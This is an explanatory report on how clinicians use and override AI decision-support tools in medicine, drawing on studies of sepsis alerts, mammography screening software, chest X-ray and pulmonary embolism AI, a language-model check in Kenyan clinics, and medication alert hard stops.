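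| Arrangement | Errors in 800 ordinary cases | Errors in 200 unusual cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 80 (10%) | 50 (25%) | 130 |
| Tool advises on every case | 40 (5%) | 80 (40%) | 120 |
| Tool abstains on unusual cases, assumption holds | 40 (5%) | 50 (25%) | 90 |
| Tool abstains, but clinicians then err more often | 40 (5%) | 70 (35%) | 110 |

Abstention prevents 30 errors if clinicians' error rate on unusual cases stays at 25% when they see the notice, but only 10 if the notice raises it to 35%.

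Researchers have usually tested abstention by simulation, combining past answers from clinicians and software. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* describes one such retrospective study of mammograms, in which software handled the clear cases and radiologists the uncertain ones. The combination had a sensitivity of 89.8%, compared with 87.2% for the average radiologist and 84.6% for the software alone. Its specificity was also the highest of the three. A retrospective study can't show how radiologists would act if the software left a scan to them.

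### What clinicians do when a tool abstains

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested the assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The vignettes were based on 45 real patients and covered the same three causes of acute respiratory failure as the team's earlier experiment on explanations. A patient could have more than one cause. The clinicians judged how likely each cause was and decided whether to treat it.

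Each clinician first assessed three patients without AI, then six with it. The study randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the model's predictions and 134 to see a message that the model "defers to you" in place of any prediction likely to be wrong. The second group had to confirm, before continuing, that the message expressed no opinion about the patient. The table covers only the conditions for which the model was usually wrong.

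| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated without needing it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatment but did not get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |

Withholding the wrong predictions eliminated the extra unnecessary treatment but did not reduce the extra missed treatment. The rise in missed treatment from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, but the overall difference in accuracy (62% versus 55%) was not. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be the worse error in respiratory failure because delaying antibiotics can be dangerous.

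The evidence for undertreatment is weaker than the evidence that wrong predictions do harm. Abstention brought clinicians almost back to their unaided level of diagnostic accuracy, which the researchers had registered as their main outcome. The rise in missed diagnoses, from 39% to 46%, was not statistically significant. Clinicians also always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness or practice may have affected the comparison with those cases.

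The experiment favored abstention in one respect, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. They did this to separate clinicians' reactions from the quality of the selection. They withheld 28 of the 135 predictions and included some correct ones, about 11% of the 28, to imitate an imperfect mechanism. A real tool would not have the diagnoses, so it would probably withhold more correct predictions and show more wrong ones.

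Clinicians may have taken the message as a hint that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had confirmed otherwise. They also still saw the model's other predictions, which may have drawn their attention to those conditions. Missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice and by 2 points among those who had. Training might therefore help, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to compare the groups reliably.

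A hospital alert that shows nothing when it abstains could cause more confusion than the message in this experiment. If the hypothetical sepsis alert displays no banner, the physician can't tell whether the patient has a low score or the tool has abstained, so the screen needs to distinguish the two.

### A second look at mammograms

In German breast screening, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently, and if either finds something suspicious, a group of radiologists decides whether to recall her for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports what happened when 12 screening sites introduced software from the company Vara into routine care. The study, called PRAIM, covered 463,094 women and 119 radiologists between July 2021 and February 2023.

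The software tagged the least suspicious 57% of scans as normal, and radiologists could see this tag before opening the scan. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it displayed nothing until the radiologist had read the scan. If the radiologist called the scan unsuspicious, an alert then marked the worrying area and prompted a second look. The radiologist could accept or reject the alert. The remaining 42% or so received no prediction.

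The AI group consists of the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used the software. The adjusted figures account for differences in who read the scans and how the software classified them.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Cancers detected, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |
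| Women recalled, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |

After adjustment, detection was 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and the small difference in recalls could be due to chance. The second-look prompt appeared for 2,233 women, fewer than 1 in 100. Radiologists accepted it for 1,077 of them (48%), which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues believe that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, though the other radiologist might have noticed some. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected prompts pointed to a real cancer, but the researchers plan to find out from two to three years of follow-up.

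The main weakness of PRAIM is that radiologists chose, scan by scan, whether to use the AI software. Some used it to read the scans tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the usual software had better tools for examining suspicious areas. This moved cancers into the comparison group. The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan to adjust for it. Their checks suggest that the adjustment worked, but the recall result depends heavily on it, since the unadjusted recall rate was higher with AI. Vara also funded the study and took part in its design and interpretation.

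A smaller British study supports the same conclusion. Researchers in Aberdeen used the AI's opinion only after human readers had decided not to recall a woman. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that this detected 11 cancers in addition to the 106 that routine screening had found among 10,889 women.

Some of the extra cancers found in PRAIM may have been overdiagnosed, meaning they did not need treatment. The one additional cancer per 1,000 women included 0.6 cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk duct. Many such growths never become dangerous. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening appointments. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that a Swedish trial called MASAI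 randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported or standard screening. Over two years, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers*. The trial established that AI-supported screening was no worse on this measure. But its software also decided whether one or two radiologists would read a scan, so the trial did not test the second-look prompt.

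### Scans that no radiologist reads

Radiologists in PRAIM could override a normal tag. In the AI group, 8,032 scans tagged normal still went to the group discussion, leading to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the scans tagged normal, recalls would have been 15% lower than with standard reading and detection 16.7% higher.

That calculation counts only the cancers that radiologists found, and the tag may have made them less thorough. They found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 tagged scans in the AI group and 0.23 in the comparison group. These rates are based on only 20 and 25 cancers, and some radiologists may have moved worrying scans to the other software. Still, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on a scan tagged normal and 30 seconds on one without a prediction, so it is plausible that they paid less attention to tagged scans.

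A trial in Córdoba, Spain, published in March 2026, gives a better estimate of what unread scans would contain. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes how Elías-Cabot and colleagues applied two strategies to the same 31,301 women. Under the standard strategy, two radiologists read every scan without AI. Under the AI strategy, software scored each scan from 1 to 10 and classified those scoring 7 or less as normal without a human reading them. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

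| | Standard strategy | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Scans read by radiologists | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Cancers detected | 198 | 228 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The AI strategy reduced radiologists' readings by 63.6% and detected more cancers, but recalls rose by more than the limit the researchers had set in advance. It found 54 cancers that standard reading missed, but missed 24 that standard reading found. Eleven of those 24 were among the 19,917 scans that the software classified as normal. Nine of the 11 were in tomosynthesis scans, which combine X-rays from several angles.

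In the trial, the standard readers found these 11 cancers. In a screening programme that used only the AI strategy, no radiologist would have seen the scans, so nobody could have overridden the software. The women would have learned of their cancers only through symptoms or at a later screening. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the researchers called for more study of the legal and safety issues.

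The best argument for leaving these scans unread is how much work it takes to find each cancer. The Córdoba figures amount to one missed cancer per 1,811 unread scans. Radiologists in PRAIM spent an average of 39 seconds on scans tagged normal, so reading 1,811 scans once would take about 20 hours, and the reader might still miss the cancer. Where radiologists are scarce, they might save more lives by spending those hours on other work.

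But the extra cancers in Córdoba were all found on scans that radiologists read, so a programme could have that benefit and still have radiologists read the others. In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every scan, and the reading workload still fell by 44%, according to AuntMinnieEurope. A programme that wants to leave some scans unread by radiologists should therefore compare its plan with single reading as well as standard double reading.

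### Background checks in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a language model tool called AI Consult to check clinicians' work during visits. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. The first version of AI Consult gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians used this version in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

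Since January 2025, the tool has run in the background. Each time the clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, OpenAI's GPT-4o model checks what the clinician has written so far and returns one of three colours:

- Green means no concern and appears as a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
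- Red means a possible danger to the patient. It opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though the clinician can still reject the advice.

Penda took several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Developers set the thresholds between colours by giving the model written instructions and examples. For instance, missing vital signs trigger a red alert. Early versions produced too many red alerts about incomplete medical histories. In testing, acknowledging one red alert could set off another check and another alert, until engineers corrected the fault.

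Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. The share of visits with a red alert on the first check fell from 45% to 35% during the study, which suggests that clinicians learned to avoid some of the errors. However, the reviewers saw only the notes, and fuller notes can make care look better than it was. When Penda called patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

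The global health organisation PATH (2025) announced a randomised trial of the tool that March. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports on 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, 52 of whom had the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. According to ReachMD, it occurred in 2.2% of visits with AI and 2.0% without, a difference that was not significant. Reviewers again found more complete notes, more appropriate diagnoses and sounder treatment plans in the AI group, without knowing which clinicians had the tool, epocrates reports. Antibiotic-related costs were also lower in that group, according to a separate ReachMD article.

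The trial therefore provides no evidence that the tool improved patients' short-term recovery, but it doesn't rule out a modest benefit or harm. If the two groups were similar in size, each had only about 100 treatment failures. Some benefits might also take longer than 14 days to appear. Njeri, a clinician, told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool she would have sent home a child who turned out to need a specialist and possibly surgery. Reducing unnecessary antibiotic use would also be worthwhile, even if patients recovered no faster.

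Researchers can also check whether better notes reflect better decisions. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) designed such a test at two clinics in Nigeria, where health workers drafted a care plan and could revise it after a language model commented. Clinic physicians examined and treated the same patients, then assessed the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. The researchers also used laboratory tests for common conditions, whose results don't depend on how well anyone writes up the visit.

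## How often physicians override, and how often they are right

Hospitals can calculate an override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians reject, from their computer logs. The rate is hard to interpret because physicians who carefully reject incorrect alerts can have the same rate as physicians who dismiss alerts at random.

### Two hospitals with the same override rate

In the earlier example, 400 of the 1,350 sepsis alerts were right and 950 were wrong. At hospital A, physicians reject 70% of the wrong alerts and 20% of the right ones. At hospital B, they reject 55% of each.

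| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| All overrides | 745 of 1,350 (55%) | 743 of 1,350 (55%) |
| Wrong alerts rejected | 665 of 950 (70%) | 523 of 950 (55%) |
| Septic patients dismissed | 80 of 400 (20%) | 220 of 400 (55%) |
| Share of overrides that were appropriate | 89% | 70% |
| Share of accepted alerts that were right | 53% | 30% |

The clearest measure of physicians' judgement is the gap between the share of wrong alerts they reject and the share of correct alerts they reject. The gap is 50 percentage points at hospital A and zero at hospital B, where physicians do no better than chance at telling wrong alerts from correct ones.

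Most studies report the share of overrides that were appropriate, which can mislead. Let *a* be the share of wrong alerts that physicians reject, *b* the share of right alerts they reject, and *v* the positive predictive value. The share of appropriate overrides is

*a*(1 − *v*) / [*a*(1 − *v*) + *bv*],

which equals 1 − *v* whenever *a* = *b*. Hospital B reaches 70% only because 70% of its alerts were wrong.

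Even hospital A's overrides may do more harm than good. Each appropriate override avoids the harm *H* of needless treatment, and each inappropriate one forgoes the benefit *B* of treatment. Overriding therefore helps patients on balance only if the appropriate share exceeds *B*/(*B* + *H*). If *B* is nine times *H*, as assumed earlier, that threshold is 90%, and hospital A falls just below it. With *H* as one unit, its overrides avoid 665 units of harm but forgo 720 units of benefit. If *B* were five times *H*, the harm avoided would exceed the benefit forgone by 265 units. The calculation assumes that patients whose alerts are dismissed go untreated, but a careful physician may keep watching a patient and start antibiotics an hour later.

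The alert log also omits the 100 septic patients whom the tool missed. To find out how often physicians overrode the tool by treating them anyway, the hospital would have to review unflagged patients.

A log also doesn't record what the physician would have done without the advice. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) uses seven clinical datasets in which clinicians first gave a diagnosis unaided, then saw real or simulated AI advice, then made a final decision. Researchers can use such data to distinguish a physician who keeps a correct diagnosis despite wrong advice from one who keeps a wrong diagnosis despite correct advice.

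### How researchers decide that an override was right

Expert reviewers read the patient's record afterwards and judge whether the physician had good reason to reject the advice. They can allow for circumstances that a rule ignores, but they see only what the record contains, and knowing how the patient fared may bias their judgement. Agreement between reviewers is only partly reassuring, because they may be consistently applying a bad criterion. In a study of medication alerts in six intensive care units at a Boston hospital, two pharmacists agreed on 92% of overrides, but they were applying criteria fixed in advance.

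Patients often recover despite a bad decision, so later outcomes can mislead even though they seem more objective. If a physician dismisses a sepsis alert and then prescribes antibiotics for a chest infection, the patient's recovery is no evidence that the override was right. Small studies can also miss harm because it is rare. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) found no drug injuries after 43 overrides of warnings about "contraindicated" drug combinations. With so few cases, the true injury rate could still be as high as 7%.

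Guidelines give every reviewer the same standard, but they are written for typical patients. A reviewer who strictly applied a sepsis guideline would conclude that the physician was wrong to withhold antibiotics from the dying woman who wanted only comfort care. The Boston reviewers avoided this problem by accepting an override if the drug was for a dying patient's comfort and the dose was reasonable.

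### Overrides of medication alerts

Most measurements of override quality come from studies of medication alerts. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2017) covers three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers warnings about drug interactions in primary care between 2009 and 2011. The table adds the Boston intensive care study and an earlier study of outpatient prescriptions.

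| Setting | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Lowest share, by type of alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatients | 53% | 53% | 12% (kidney function) |
| Inpatients | 73% | About 60% | 2% (kidney function) |
| Primary care, drug interactions only | 60% | 68% | – |
| Intensive care | 89% | 82% | 14% (patient's age) |

These rates fall within the 46% to 96% range that Poly and colleagues found. The intensive care units had both the highest override rate and the highest share of appropriate overrides, so a high override rate can result from poor alerts.

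The share of overrides that were appropriate varied widely by type of alert. Among Nanji's inpatients, 98% of overrides of duplicate-drug warnings were appropriate, compared with 2% of overrides of advice to change a drug because of poor kidney function. But in the intensive care units, about half of the overridden kidney alerts concerned electrolytes such as potassium, and the researchers considered those alerts clinically unimportant. A hospital therefore has to evaluate each rule separately, because a category such as "kidney alerts" can include both important and unimportant warnings.

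The intensive care study also offers some evidence that overrides reviewers judged inappropriate are more often followed by harm. Patients had a possible or definite drug injury after 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. The reviewers who looked for injuries did not know how their colleagues had rated the overrides. However, 52 of the 56 injuries were only "possible", meaning that the patient's illness might have caused them instead.

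The figures have two other weaknesses. In the primary care study, the reviewers sampled only the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, and other clinicians may have had better or worse reasons for overriding. Also, researchers who review only overridden alerts cannot tell how many correct alerts physicians accepted, so they cannot calculate the gap that separates hospital A from hospital B. McCoy, Waitman and colleagues (2011), in *A framework for evaluating the appropriateness of clinical decision support alerts*, recommend assessing the alert and the response together. Their categories include justifiable overrides, failures to follow a good alert, and harm from following a bad one.

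*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* applies this approach to 20 frequently overridden alerts, sampling both accepted and rejected ones. Many physicians who seemed to accept an alert later prescribed the same drug again. The researchers counted a repeat order within 48 hours as an override, though a simple log would have recorded the alert as accepted.

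### Overrides of AI in routine care

Evidence about AI advice in routine care is scarcer. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. A large US academic health system introduced the software at eight sites between 2019 and 2022. The data cover 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists, and they include several years before the software was introduced.

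Radiologists rejected about 16% of the software's positive findings and diagnosed a clot in 2% to 3% of the scans it had not flagged. The software flagged only about one scan in nine, so the two kinds of override were almost equally common, at 1.7% and 1.6% of all scans. A hospital that counted only rejected flags would have missed nearly half of the overrides.

Radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them properly. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues do not settle which explanation is correct, and add that fear of liability for a missed clot could also encourage agreement. Radiologists diagnosed clots in about 10% of scans both before and after the software arrived, and patients' death rates hardly changed. These figures are somewhat reassuring,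 but a modest rise in errors might not show in either.

The researchers also measured how often each radiologist moved the cursor over an alert's key image before signing the report. Radiologists who did this least (for 8% of alerts) and those who did it most (45%) both rejected 19% of positive findings, while a group in between rejected 9%. The first group may have bypassed the alerts, much like hospital B, and the second may have examined them critically, much like hospital A. Without an independent diagnosis for each scan, nobody can say which group was more often right.

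After five years, some radiologists still rejected about half of the positive findings, while others accepted nearly all. Part of this spread is probably due to chance, because the quarter of radiologists with the fewest scans read a median of seven, and typically no more than one of those would have been flagged.

Follow-up scans are the closest thing to an outcome in this study, but only 3.8% of patients had one within 30 days. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot that the software missed, the radiologist and the software both found no clot on 54% of the follow-up scans. When radiologists had rejected a clot that the software flagged, both found a clot on 31%. The reported percentages imply that these groups contained only 48 and 26 patients. A clot may have dissolved with treatment or formed after the first scan, so the later scan can't show whether the radiologist or the software was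 right about the earlier one.

### How radiologists combine AI predictions with their own judgement

An experiment can supply the independent standard that routine care lacks. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first circulated in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. For each X-ray, they estimated the probability of each abnormality and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The standard came from five experienced chest radiologists, and an abnormality counted as present if their average estimate exceeded 50%.

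The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and the radiologists moved their estimates towards its predictions when they saw them. But seeing the predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. It improved accuracy when the AI predicted that an abnormality was very unlikely and reduced it when the prediction was uncertain. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced radiologists' average error by 4%.

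To explain this, the team estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each source of information. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*). In simplified form, the model is

log(final odds) = *b* × log(AI evidence) + *d* × log(own odds),

where "AI evidence" is the factor by which the AI's prediction should multiply the odds. Someone who combines independent evidence correctly has *b* = *d* = 1. The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight.

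For example, suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of an abnormality, which is odds of 0.25. If the AI's prediction is independent evidence that should multiply those odds by six, the correct odds are 1.5, or a 60% chance. With the estimated weights, the radiologist ends up at 32%.

The AI sometimes did harm because of a second error, which the team calls signal dependence neglect. Radiologists treated the AI's prediction as separate evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they were reading. Underweighting the prediction cannot explain the harm, since a radiologist who moves too little in the right direction still improves. Suppose a radiologist has noticed a faint shadow, and the AI gives a 30% probability because of that shadow. The radiologist has already taken the shadow into account, so the 30% may be a reason for less concern, even if only 10% of patients have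 the abnormality. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates, although combining the information correctly would have lowered them.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the best policy usually assigned the case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who did not see the AI's prediction. Even when they assumed that missing an abnormality was very harmful, the best policy involved radiologists in only 51% of cases. If radiologists had correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own information, the best policy would have paired them with the AI far more often.

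The results may not apply to experienced users of a tool. Participants had only instructions and 50 example cases to learn how far to trust the AI, whereas the radiologists in the embolism study had years to learn this. The policy also considers one abnormality at a time. "Accurate" means close to the panel's opinion, so a radiologist who correctly disagreed with all five experts would count as wrong, though the main findings held under several other ways of constructing the standard.

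According to Agarwal and colleagues, neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which radiologists benefited from AI. They report that a later analysis, *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically. These findings are a reason not to give only senior physicians the freedom to override.

### Should hospitals limit overriding?

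One argument for limiting overrides is that physicians often reject advice that is better than their own judgement. The X-ray experiment supports this for a narrow task in which the AI outperformed most participants. The inpatient study supports it for drug choices that depend on kidney function, where almost every override was inappropriate. Physicians who used their discretion also corrected little of the bias in the algorithm that predicted costs. Even overrides that are usually right can leave patients worse off, as at hospital A, if ignoring a correct warning does much more harm than following a needless one.

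Others argue that physicians have information the model lacks. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe a patient who says they have not been taking their medicine, which the chart does not show. They reject the view that overrides are failures to minimise. However, they work for a company with its own clinical AI platform and have not yet reported tests of their approach. The X-ray experiment independently supports the argument, because clinical history made radiologists more accurate. Developers can give a model the written history, though, so physicians' advantage will shrink for recorded facts. It will last longer for a patient's appearance or a wish that nobody has written down.

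A high acceptance rate does not prove good judgement either. Singh and colleagues imagine three clinicians who receive the same correct advice to start a heart drug. One checks the patient's blood results and accepts. Another agrees with the evidence but has never started the drug alone, so he refers the patient to a specialist. The third accepts because she accepts 95% of all recommendations. Forcing the second clinician to comply could be dangerous, and the third would provide no protection if the advice were wrong.

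Another reason to let physicians override a model is that all its users share its errors. Suppose physicians and a model each miss 10% of patients with a disease. If physicians' errors were independent, three physicians who saw the same patient would all miss the disease only 0.1% of the time. A model given the same information at each visit would miss the same 10% of patients every time, at every hospital that uses it. Real physicians share training and blind spots, so their advantage is smaller. It disappears if they stop forming their own opinions, which may explain the fall in rejections in the embolism study.

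The case for limiting physicians' overrides is strongest when the patient's record contains nearly everything relevant to the decision and someone has measured the errors of both the tool and its users. Advice to change a drug because of a blood test can meet these conditions. A sepsis alert usually does not, because the decision depends on how the patient looks and what the patient wants. Before restricting overrides of any alert, a hospital should measure how often its physicians reject that alert when it is right and when it is wrong.

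## Designing the override process

How well physicians reject wrong alerts depends partly on the hospital's override process. The hospital has to decide who may override an alert, when the tool prompts for a response, how much effort an override takes and what reason the clinician must record. It also has to decide which colleagues are told of the override, who reviews it, and how a clinician can reverse it if the patient gets worse.

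### Who may override

Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, received an alert that one of her patients had sepsis. She was sure the alert was wrong because it ignored the patient's leukaemia, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which summarises a newspaper report from June 2023. Beebe said hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol for every flagged patient unless a physician approved an exception. The hospital replied that its protocols were recommended, not required, and that it would discipline a nurse only for a decision that blatantly violated professional standards. A nurse who fears discipline may still treat a recommendation as an order, so hospitals should state in writing what nurses may do without a physician's approval.

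Scientific American reported in 2026 that a nurse named Hart refused to give intravenous fluids to a woman whom an AI system had flagged for sepsis. She had a dialysis catheter, and Hart feared that her kidneys could not clear the fluid and that it would collect in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluids anyway because of the alert. A physician overheard them and ordered a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid. A hospital in the article says its AI supports clinicians' judgement and does not supersede it, but the physician became involved in Hart's dispute by chance, not because of a rule.

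National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses, holds that nurses have a right to override AI decisions within their scope of practice. It surveyed more than 2,300 nurses in early 2024, according to ASRN's *Nurses Don't Trust Employers To Safely Implement AI Tools*. Fierce Healthcare's *National Nurses United pushes back against deployment of 'unproven' AI in healthcare* reports that, among respondents whose hospitals used an algorithm to predict patients' outcomes, 40% said they could not override a prediction they disagreed with. The respondents included the union's own members, and the union is more critical of AI than other US unions, according to Mills Rodrigo in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*, so the figure is not a national estimate. The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act*, introduced in October 2025, would protect health professionals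 who override AI.

There is a case for involving a physician, because a nurse may not know why the team wants a treatment and a septic patient can deteriorate while staff argue. But if the nurse must get approval before refusing, a patient like Hart's receives the fluid while the nurse looks for a physician, and the fluid is hard to remove once given. A safer rule would let the nurse hold the treatment but require an immediate call to a physician, who would decide within a few minutes.

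### Asking clinicians to confirm, dismiss or wait

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis tool from Johns Hopkins University, prompts clinicians to respond explicitly to each alert. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes its screen, where a physician or other prescriber can confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information arrives. Nurses have their own assessment section, but only prescribers can order treatment. The screen lists the measurements behind the alert and stars the most influential ones.

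The developers also changed when the tool sends alerts. Clinicians wanted signs they could check at the bedside, so the version in use sent an alert only after an indicator of organ dysfunction appeared. This reduces warning time somewhat, but a physician who can verify an alert has better grounds for accepting or rejecting it. In an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Beebe complains that notifications from a wearable sensor were too vague to act on.

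TREWS produced 31,591 alerts over two years at five hospitals. Clinicians answered 89% of them, 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. They kept using the tool even though they confirmed sepsis in only 38% of the alerts they evaluated. Staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. The difference can't be attributed to the three buttons alone, because the hospitals, the models and the training also differed. Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 clinicians at one of the TREWS hospitals and caution that these clinicians' enthusiasm may be unusual.

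A 2022 study by Adams and colleagues analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics, to see whether prompt responses to its alerts were associated with better survival. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, reports that when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the adjusted death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%.

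*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls this study a trial, but nobody randomised how quickly clinicians responded. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that patients whose clinicians responded later may have had smaller or overwhelmed care teams. The invented figures below show how that could mislead. In them, response time makes no difference to survival on either type of ward.

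| | Confirmed promptly | Not confirmed promptly |
|---|---|---|
| Well-staffed wards (10% die) | 800 patients, 80 deaths | 200 patients, 20 deaths |
| Overstretched wards (20% die) | 400 patients, 80 deaths | 600 patients, 120 deaths |
| All patients | 160 of 1,200 die (13.3%) | 140 of 800 die (17.5%) |

Prompt confirmation appears to cut deaths by almost a quarter, although it has no effect on them. Adams and colleagues adjusted for how patients presented and how ill they were, which removes some differences of this kind, but only those in the record. The bias could also run the other way if staff respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death. Every patient in the analysis had triggered an alert, so the comparison provides little evidence of how patients would have fared without TREWS.

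A cluster-randomised trial would be a better test. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, describes such a trial in Thailand, which tested a different alert. In the alert group, 68% of septic patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under standard care. This is better evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, but it doesn't show that requiring an answer to the alert does.

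### Five levels of effort

The hospital next chooses how much work it takes to go against the advice.

| Level | What the clinician must do |
|---|---|
| Passive display | Nothing |
| Soft stop | Close a window |
| Soft stop with reason | Choose or type a reason |
| Second approval | Get a pharmacist or colleague to agree |
| Absolute hard stop | Change the order, because nobody can approve it |

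The last two are both hard stops. However, *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* applies the term to any alert that demands a response, so two studies of "hard stops" may have tested different things.

Passive displays have the weakest evidence in prescribing. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review, found only positive results for them, but none of the studies was a randomised trial. Evidence from outside prescribing suggests a simple display can be enough. CONCERN, a system that estimates risk partly from patterns in nurses' documentation, gives each patient an hourly green, yellow or red score. CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients* reports a 35.6% lower risk of death with CONCERN in a randomised study of nearly 60,000 patients. The study did not compare the score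 with a more forceful alert.

*Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018), the main review of hard stops, covers 32 articles, four of which compared hard stops directly with soft ones. Three of the four favoured hard stops, including one in which blocking duplicate laboratory tests saved more money. The fourth, on renewing orders for patient restraints, found no difference. According to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, 11 of 15 studies of care delivery reported improvement, compared with half of the studies of patients' health. None compared how often patients were harmed under the two designs. Hard stops evidently change what clinicians do, but the review does not establish whether they make patients safer.

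### A hard stop that delayed treatment

In *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe how their team looked for such harm in a randomised trial of a near hard stop. The trial began in August 2006 and included almost 2,000 clinicians at two hospitals in Philadelphia. The alert concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. For half of the clinicians, the computer blocked the second drug. The other half received a warning call from a pharmacist, which was the existing practice.

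The alert described the combination as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. A clinician could get past it by calling the pharmacy or by recording in the alert window that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems.

The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician did not order the blocked drug again within ten minutes. That happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57%), compared with 20 of 148 occasions (13.5%) in the other group when an order would have triggered an alert. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined, though the groups still differed at the end.

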